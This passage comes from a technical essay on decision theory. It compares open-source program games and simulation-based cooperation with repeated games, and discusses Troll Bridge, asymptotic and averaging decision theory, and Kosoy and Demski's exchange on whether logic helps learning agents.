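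5s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 4s

which is below 3 if s is below 1/2.

A program that alternates, starting with "defect", is always one step ahead of the copier. It gets 5 if the run stops at an odd step and 0 if it stops at an even one. Its expected payoff is

5 × [s + s(1 − s)² + s(1 − s)⁴ + …] = 5/(2 − s)

which is below 3 if s is below 1/3.

Steady cooperation, permanent defection and alternation are the only strategies that need checking. The copier's next answer depends only on the program's current one, so at least one best response has a fixed reply to "cooperate" and a fixed reply to "defect". Against a copier that starts by cooperating, every such pair of replies produces one of these three patterns.

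Now suppose that the players repeat the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma forever with discount factor γ, and that one of them plays tit-for-tat. The other player's total values are

always cooperating: 3/(1 − γ)

always defecting: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

alternating: 5/(1 − γ²)

Cooperating is better than always defecting if γ is above 1/2, and better than alternating if γ is above 2/3. With γ = 1 − s, these are the same thresholds as before, because the run stops at step n with probability s(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also round n's share of the total weight in the repeated game.

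| Stopping probability s | Matching γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.40 | 2.63 |

Assuming a one-step lag is optimistic, since simulating another program takes time. If copying takes L steps, we replace 1 − s with (1 − s)ᴸ in both conditions. With L = 10, permanent defection gives no advantage only if s is below about 6.7%, and alternating in blocks of ten steps gives none only if s is below about 4.0%. A slow simulation therefore has the same effect as long gaps between rounds.

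The correspondence also holds for Newcomb's problem if the predictor is a program that starts with a full box and then copies the agent's last answer. The expected payoff is $1,000 + $1,000,000s for permanent two-boxing and $1,001,000/(2 − s) for alternating, starting with two-boxing. Both are below the $1,000,000 from permanent one-boxing if s is below 0.999. This matches the learning version's condition that γ is above 0.001, although the agent here is paid only once.

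ASP is different because the predictor stops at a point the agent can work out, while the agent continues. After that point, no answer from the predictor depends on what the agent does, so the agent is like a player who knows it is in the last round. In Kosoy's game, neither program can determine that it has reached this stage.

### Simulations within simulations

Researchers studying games between programs had already found a similar correspondence. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When this program plays against itself, each simulation may start another, until one cooperates without simulating. Each simulation above it then copies this answer, so both players cooperate.

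The payoffs above give the same two thresholds, with ε in place of s. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average. One that defects at random with a fixed probability can gain only if ε is above 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that cooperates 80% of the time averages 3.016.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let both agents watch the same simulation of their encounter before they act. A single simulation would not help, because agents who have seen one know that they are in the real world and that their choice can no longer affect the other's. But if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that the device refuses to run another, no agent can tell whether it is real. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one with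 discounting. The deepest simulation, which starts last, corresponds to the first round.

Under the equivalence, the bad equilibria of repeated games carry over along with the good ones. In an example from the same paper, one agent demands to defect while its opponent cooperates whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. With a 1% refusal rate and the payoffs above, the opponent averages about 2.7 and the demanding agent about 3.2. The opponent still accepts, because resisting could lead to permanent defection and an average close to 1.

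All of these programs respond to what the opponent does. A program could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so that it would defect against even a trivially reworded copy. Such a program has no natural counterpart in a repeated game, where players see actions and not code. In the comments on *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, one contributor expects a strong correspondence with repeated games only for programs that respond to each other's predicted outputs.

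Proof-based programs can meet that condition too. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that cooperates if it can prove its opponent will cooperate forms a cooperative equilibrium with the simulating program. One player can therefore rely on proof while the other relies on simulation.

Moving from proof to learned prediction is harder. Two proof-based programs of this kind cooperate because of Löb's theorem. If each program instead cooperates with the probability that it expects from the other, any shared expectation proves correct, whether it is 100%, 37% or 0%. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a program that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than it expects from its opponent, which leaves full cooperation as the only stable result. But this program is not a best response to itself. If it adds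 one percentage point, a player facing it could cooperate only 99% of the time, still receive full cooperation, and get an average payoff of 3.02 instead of 3.

### A missing history

The match with repeated games is less reliable when there are three or more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level averages about 357 simulations, and the process may never end.

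Simulating only one opponent at random avoids the explosion but loses information. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was reacting to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation. In a repeated game, the record of past rounds would show who defected first.

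To ensure that the simulations always end, Cooper and colleagues give the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program reads from the sequence which step it is on, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, which then run as if on earlier steps. With this shared randomness, the programs can support any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold it down to. Without it, Cooper and colleagues find no simple general relationship with repeated games, though one remains if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. They also prove that, without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't support every outcome that programs comparing each other's text can.

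A logical learner may lack even an individual history. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Demski mentions a strategy for deterministic repeated games, similar to one called Pavlov, that learns the best response to an environment without other agents. When it meets a copy of itself, it converges to an outcome where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Pavlov itself repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. If two Pavlov players start with one cooperating and the other defecting, the cooperator gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, switch to cooperating, and cooperate from then on. Demski concedes that the related strategy converges slowly and that other strategies are harder to exploit. A permanent defector can exploit Pavlov, averaging 3 while Pavlov averages 0.5.

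Demski did not see how to translate this strategy for agents based on logical induction. Such an agent may never have met a similar situation before. It generalises from any sufficiently similar computation, and these computations do not form a definite sequence of rounds. The agent therefore can't follow the rule "repeat your last action if it went well" unless something determines which computation counts as the last.

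The program games build in the missing earlier rounds, as numbered steps or nested simulations. Two real agents would each have to decide which smaller computations count as earlier rounds, and they could decide differently. A reader of Demski's account of logical time asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible versions of it. This matters because tit-for-tat in a single encounter works only if both agents treat the same computations as the record of earlier rounds.

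### Troll Bridge

Exploration seems to have a good counterpart in logic. Some proof-based agents follow the "chicken rule", under which they take any action that they prove they won't take. This stops them from ruling out an action merely because they can prove that they don't take it. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, connects this rule to random exploration in three steps. In the first, the agent takes any action to which it assigns a probability of zero. The second extends this to any action with a probability below ε, and in the third, the agent takes each action at random with probability ε. All of these rules give the agent some basis for judging every action.

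The Troll Bridge problem, which also defeats policy selection, shows what this comparison misses. The troll punishes crossing for a bad reason, which in the purely logical version means crossing when PA is inconsistent. Here staying put pays 0, a safe crossing pays 10 and an explosion pays −10. A proof-based agent that takes the action with the highest proven payoff can reason in PA as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
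2. From the agent's code, it crossed because PA also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. The two proofs conflict unless the agent stays put. But the agent crosses, and PA can prove this from the agent's run, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.

So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it outright, and the agent stays put.

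Staying put is understandable, since the agent can't prove that PA is consistent, but it is troubling that the agent reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, though it should do better. If it gave PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But if it accepts what it can prove and follows the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing under that rule, a similar argument makes it certain that crossing would yield −10. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

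One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that proves crossing is safe has proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. The post's author replied that a chess player shouldn't judge a move by assuming that only a mad player would make it, because the player has to work out the move's consequences before calling it mad. The author's position seems stronger, at least for an agent that can weigh the risk.

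Troll Bridge also casts doubt on using proof length to judge what would happen if an agent acted differently. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* used an earlier, mathematical form of the problem to argue against that idea. Time of proof may therefore be a useful way to picture logical time without being a sound basis for decisions.

A logical inductor that explores at random falls between the two versions. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 in each round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing. The argument works because a trader can bet a very large amount on anything proven, which forces the agent to believe it. Demski notes that an agent that follows logic more loosely may avoid this outcome.

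The obvious translation for an ordinary reinforcement learner is a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses while exploring. If the learner initially estimates the value of crossing at 1 and of staying put at 0, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If its initial estimate for crossing is −1, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 each time and never learns that crossing deliberately is safe. The outcome depends on the initial estimate, whereas in the original problem a proof makes refusing to cross inevitable.

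A harsher troll could demand that the learner already have a record of successful crossings. No learner could build up such a record, because every attempt would end in an explosion, so there would be nothing wrong with refusing to cross. This version removes the circular argument, which Demski thinks is what made the problem interesting.

Demski suspects that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners would handle problems like Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept failing. Their success wouldn't show the right way to reason about the bridge. A capable learner presumably comes to reason logically at some level, even if its learning algorithm contains no explicit logic. One could still ask how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof. Kosoy suggested studying this with a version of infra-Bayesianism that includes provability logic, but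 did not know what the result would be.

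## What does the comparison teach about decision theory?

In September 2019, a few weeks after the exchange about ASP, Demski argued that a theory of learning should mention logic, even if capable learners would end up reasoning logically anyway. The argument compares logic with prediction. An agent that wants reward doesn't value accurate predictions for their own sake, but researchers usually assume that learning to predict helps it act. Demski thinks that learning to reason helps in a similar way.

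Rewards are often too rare to learn from quickly. A delivery robot that earns a reward once an hour gets 24 chances a day to find out whether its way of acting works. If it also predicts its next camera image every second, it gets 86,400 chances a day to find out whether its model of the street is right. Hypotheses that predict the images well tend to be useful for delivering parcels too. The robot can even learn from prediction before it has acted, by watching the traffic.

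Demski's third task is logic. Between real decisions, an agent can practise on puzzles it makes up, for example by guessing what a program will return and then running it. This practice requires no new observations, so the agent can learn something about a situation before it has observed anything like it. Demski doesn't limit the practice to programs that are sure to finish, because any limit might exclude something useful.

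One objection is that an agent could judge its strategies by reward alone and still benefit from prediction, because some strategies could make predictions internally. Building prediction into the theory would then add only an initial preference for certain strategies. Demski concedes that this may be all one can show within the usual theory of regret, for logic as well as for prediction, but finds it unsatisfying. If we expect every sufficiently intelligent agent to learn from prediction, a theory of intelligence should explain why.

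### What would show that logic helps?

Kosoy prefers to judge an agent by what one can prove about its performance, regardless of how its algorithm works. The usual standard is a regret bound, which refers only to reward. Prediction still matters, because the algorithms that Kosoy uses to prove such bounds rely on posterior sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then updates those probabilities. If an agent is 80% sure that the left of two levers gives more reward, it acts on that hypothesis about 80% of the time and acts on the alternative often enough to correct a mistake. The proof therefore shows how a predictive model leads to more reward.

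Kosoy knew of no comparable model for logic and was not convinced that logic has a meaningful connection to choosing well, but was very interested in being proved wrong.

Demski thought the two of them were using regret differently. Kosoy seemed to start from a fairly fixed notion of regret and look for ways to keep it low, while Demski was looking for a notion that captured something about intelligence. For instance, logical induction had helped Demski understand how mathematicians can make reasonable conjectures, whether or not it helps a learner earn more reward. Kosoy claimed to do both kinds of work, and said that logical induction had been one influence in the move from complete Bayesian models to incomplete ones, but didn't think logic was the important part of it.

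Logic also provides less feedback than prediction does. The robot's next camera image always arrives, but the answer to a hard logical question may not. Arbital's *Learning and logic* points out that a learner can train only on sentences simple enough for someone to check. The learner may then do badly on harder sentences without anyone being able to tell.

The essay sketches a partial remedy, in which a second learner looks for inconsistencies in the first one's probabilities. Suppose the first learner is confident that 0 has some property and that the property always passes from a number to its successor, but doubts that 1,000,000 has it. The second learner can repeatedly halve the range and, in about 20 steps, find two neighbouring numbers where these beliefs conflict. The first learner can therefore get some feedback even on a sentence that nobody can check.

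However, the first learner will always have some inconsistencies left, so what it gets right depends on which questions the second learner asks. Arbital gives no principled way to direct the questions towards what matters for a given purpose, and calls the scheme useless without one. Demski's puzzle-solving agent has the same problem, because it must work out which puzzles resemble the decisions it will face.

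### Decision problems as sequences

Kosoy and Demski agreed that one should test a decision theory on a sequence of problems. Any learner can fail a particular problem because it started with poor beliefs, so the most one can require is that it eventually does well. Demski endorsed Jack Gallagher's criterion that theorists should conceive of a decision problem as a sequence, but the algorithm that decides on one element should have no information about the whole sequence and should not depend on what it is.

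The first major proposal to treat decision problems this way was asymptotic decision theory, which dates from late 2016. In the version described in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of "embedders". An embedder is a candidate model of the environment that takes a strategy as input and returns a payoff. In each round, the agent uses a logical inductor's estimates to do the following:

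1. It plugs itself into each embedder and discards those whose payoff differs too much from the payoff it expects in reality.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates what it would get by choosing the best strategy there.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and follows the strategy that does best in it.

The agent is optimistic, but if the real payoff is lower than an embedder's estimate, that embedder becomes less likely to pass the first step.

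In a repeated version of ASP, an embedder that describes the predictor correctly applies the agent's strategy to both the prediction and the choice. It returns $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box". The agent can compare these strategies without exploring, which avoids the random two-boxing that causes other inductor-based agents to miss the $1,000,000. According to the write-up, the agent will one-box if it learns to use this embedder. But it might instead learn to use an embedder in which the box is always full. That embedder also matches reality as long as the agent one-boxes, and it returns $1,001,000 for two-boxing.

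Optimism also explains why the list of embedders has to be finite. An infinite list could include, for every number n, an embedder in which the first n presses of a button give electric shocks and every later press gives a reward. However many shocks the agent had received, there would still be an embedder in which the next press gives a reward, so the agent would keep pressing.

The original theory included a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the write-up disputes the proof. In one counterexample, two players have the same probabilities and each gets 1 if their moves match. The agent would get 1 by always making the same move, whichever move it is, so it is indifferent between the two strategies and may mix them evenly. Its opponent then does the same, and they match only half the time. A commenter who defended other parts of the original paper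 accepted that the proof contained this error. The write-up leaves a narrower guarantee as an open conjecture.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

An agent using asymptotic decision theory doesn't pay in logical counterfactual mugging, where a digit of π replaces the coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and gives the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying just looks like losing $100. A perfect account of logical counterfactuals would not change this, since handing over $100 doesn't make the digit odd.

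Demski designed averaging decision theory for such cases. *An approach to logically updateless decisions* describes an agent that calculates what each strategy on a finite list would have earned on average over the sequence so far. The agent keeps its current strategy until another is ahead by more than a small margin ε, and then switches.

Suppose that the sequence has one mugging for each decimal digit of π. The first ten are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which seven are odd and three are even. Always paying would have earned

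7 × 10,000 − 3 × 100 = $69,700

or $6,970 a round, while refusing would have earned nothing. If half of all the digits are even in the long run, paying averages $4,950, the same as with a fair coin. The agent therefore pays, even if it already knows that the digit in front of it is even.

Demski proves that this agent's long-run average falls at most ε short of the best strategy's. The proof assumes that each strategy's average approaches a limit, which a finite number of early mistakes can't change. The averages then eventually move too little to cause another switch, so the agent settles on one strategy. The theorem also assumes that the agent can work out what other strategies would have earned, which is an unsolved problem. The agent ignores any permanent effects of a single early decision.

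A more serious problem is that the result depends on the sequence. If the designer presents the same mugging as part of a sequence that contains only the even digits, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses. The predictor, the digit and the demand are all the same as before. More generally, if a share s of the digits in the sequence are odd, paying averages

10,000s − 100(1 − s) = 10,100s − 100

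which is positive when s is above about 1%. By choosing the sequence, the designer tells the agent how much weight to give to a case that the agent knows to be false. But the difficulty of the problem lies in deciding that weight, which is why Gallagher regarded the theory as cheating.

Under Gallagher's criterion, an agent may still learn from its own history, because it experiences those events in a definite order. It must work out for itself which imagined problems are relevant to the present one. Demski compares the supplied sequence to the prior in updateless decision theory. Both determine the range of possibilities the agent prepares for, though Demski admits to being more used to arbitrary priors than to arbitrary sequences. As a rule of thumb, Demski suggests choosing the broader sequence, but doesn't expect anyone to find a universal sequence.

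The comparison with priors suggests that the criterion can't remove the arbitrariness completely. An agent that looks for its own analogies must start with some tendency to treat certain problems as similar. That tendency could at least improve with experience, unlike a sequence that the designer fixes in advance.

### Promises instead of counterfactuals

Oesterheld and colleagues also study sequences of decisions, but their agents don't need to know what other actions would have paid. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for it. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward, and has to meet two requirements:

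- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises, without limit.

For example, suppose the agent can take a sure amount x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, where the bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Assume that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance. If one hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49, following it will earn at least that much on average. If another recommends the sure amount and promises x, following it will earn exactly x. The agent can't go on rejecting either hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually be at least about the larger of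 0.5 and x. To earn that much, it has to bet when x is below 0.5 and take x when it is above.

The agent does not have to get this right in the first round, and it gets feedback about π only through its rewards. The example therefore suits Kosoy's standard for judging agents, although the agent is learning to handle a mathematical question.

Another example shows why Oesterheld and colleagues don't use regret. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and nothing otherwise. If a deterministic agent takes A, it gets 0.5 when B was worth 1, and if it takes B, it gets nothing when A was worth 0.5. Its regret is 0.5 either way. Under the new requirements, it learns to take A, because a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 never fails.

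For the same reason, the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows its actual choice. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" is then right every time the agent tests it. This argument doesn't cover every version of ASP. Suppose a slow predictor can't foresee when the agent will test two-boxing, and leaves the box full in those rounds. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,000,500 will then pass its tests too, so the agent can't settle on one-boxing.

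Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to choose the action. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Outside some trivial cases, no agent can meet the requirements with only as much computing time as its hypotheses have.

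Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. They can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, each player can guarantee itself 1. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is possible, but so is an outcome that gives each 1.01. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the agents will reach.

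### Practice in free time

Kosoy's own proposal, the Turing reinforcement learner that replaces a slow program X with its fast equivalent Y, comes closest to a model of how practice at reasoning leads to reward. Kosoy concluded from this example that the agent needs both physical and mathematical samples, and the same requirement applies to any claim about the world combined with a purely mathematical claim. The number of samples needed of each kind depends on how improbable the claim initially seemed to the agent.

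Suppose that learning a claim with an initial probability of 1 in 2ᵇ takes about b bits of evidence, and that each round supplies one bit. The rule that links the opaque box to X is short, with b = 20. The same rule stated in terms of Y has b = 10,000, because Y is a long program. An agent that learned the rule about Y directly would need about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years at one round a day. An agent that learned the rule about X and then compared the programs would need about 20 rounds, as long as it had enough free time to compare them.

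In this model, practice on pure computation helps the agent earn rewards much sooner, which is largely what Demski had hoped for, and Demski agreed that it would capture some of the idea. But the agent learns by running programs and never proves a theorem, and Kosoy thinks that researchers don't need formal logic to study this and shouldn't use it. Demski was also interested in programs that take too long to run. An agent might learn to judge these by testing its ways of reasoning on programs it can run. Kosoy described the whole proposal as "rather half-baked" and hadn't worked out the details, so it remains to be proved that an agent can meet the two-sample requirement.

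### Thinking as a kind of learning

By May 2024, Kosoy valued Demski's idea that all games are repeated games in logical time more highly than in 2019. Kosoy now conjectured that the core of intelligence lies in learning algorithms, and that a learner adopts deduction because it works. Such a learner could find out from experience which axioms are useful. Theorists would then no longer have to choose the agent's axioms, a need that was part of Kosoy's complaint about logic "inserted ad hoc".

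Kosoy's framework of metacognitive agents divides learning into a physical part, about the real environment, and a logical part called metalearning, which works through something like thought experiments. It does this mainly because real environments contain traps, meaning actions that do irreversible harm. If one of two unmarked buttons destroys the agent, it can't find out which one by trying both. It could in principle calculate the best action from its beliefs, but this usually takes far too much computation. Metalearning approximates that calculation with less computation by letting the agent practise on imagined environments, where mistakes do no damage, and then apply what it has learned. The computing power available for metalearning plays the role of logical time, because it determines how much the agent can practise before it acts.

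Kosoy hopes to use this framework to extend the conclusions of infra-Bayesian haggling, a line of work on repeated games, to single encounters. In a repeated two-player game, infra-Bayesian learning guarantees an agent only the payoff it could secure against any opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, a result Kosoy found disappointing. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues that the agents typically do better and reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which neither player could gain without the other losing. Mutual defection is not efficient, because both players prefer mutual cooperation.

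The post describes its argument as an informal sketch. It covers only a toy model with no hypotheses that involve chance, and it allows for exceptions even in two-player games. In the later comment, Kosoy claimed that the agents converge to efficient outcomes but had not written out a full proof. The proof seemed fairly straightforward to Kosoy without chance, but might be "quite hairy" with it. The claim holds only in a certain limit, and under assumptions about the learning algorithm that Kosoy called plausible but did not yet fully understand. The extension to single encounters relies on all of this, so it is still a research programme.

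### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines learning and logical correlation in a different way. Its agent uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions, so it can treat its own actions as evidence about agents that seem to reason as it does. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates, as evidential decision theory recommends. It can do this without the copy's source code or a proof that the two will act alike.

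The agent expects such similarities because its prior gives more probability to worlds with short descriptions. Suppose two agents have programs of 100 bits each. If the programs are unrelated, describing both takes about 200 bits. If the second is a copy of the first, 110 bits might be enough. If the prior halves a world's probability for each extra bit, the world with the copy is then 2⁹⁰ times as probable as any particular world with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior of this kind, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A learner's preference for simple explanations can thus produce the correlation that comes from known source code in the logical version.

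Agents that learn to predict each other also face an especially difficult form of the realizability problem. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses may change the first agent's best policy. We then have to add this new policy to the second agent's hypotheses, which may change that agent's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues define a universal predictor whose hypotheses can consistently include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that it exists.

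They also prove that agents whose hypotheses include the truth converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. This is a strong result about mutual prediction, but the agents are highly idealised and can stay wrong about actions they don't take. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for instance, an agent might correctly predict in every round that it will two-box and find the opaque box empty, without ever learning that one-boxing would have won it the million. The agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions.

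### Learning what source code means

None of these theorems about learners is a translation of an earlier theorem about proofs, although logical induction partly inspired the work of Oesterheld and colleagues. The results closest to a direct translation are the equivalences between repeated games and programs that simulate each other, such as the one Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved. Otherwise, the analogy has mainly led to new requirements, including Gallagher's criterion and Kosoy's two kinds of sample, and to suggestions about what to prove next.

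One of these suggestions would join the two versions directly. In 2019, Kosoy proposed studying a population of learners that meet in pairs, see each other's source code and play a single game. In each encounter, an agent would face a known program once, as in the logical version. Over many encounters with different programs, it would learn from experience what source code means. It might find, for example, that comments never affect what a program does, and so ignore the one-line program's explanation of why it defects. It might also find that certain slow predictors fill the box for agents that decide early. An agent could then learn to solve ASP, and its trust in the code would rest on evidence.

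In the later comment, Kosoy still called this case a major challenge, and believed that a solution exists but had only vague ideas about how to find it. Kosoy suspected that a solution would look more like learning how other agents think than like haggling, because haggling seems to proceed by trial and error.
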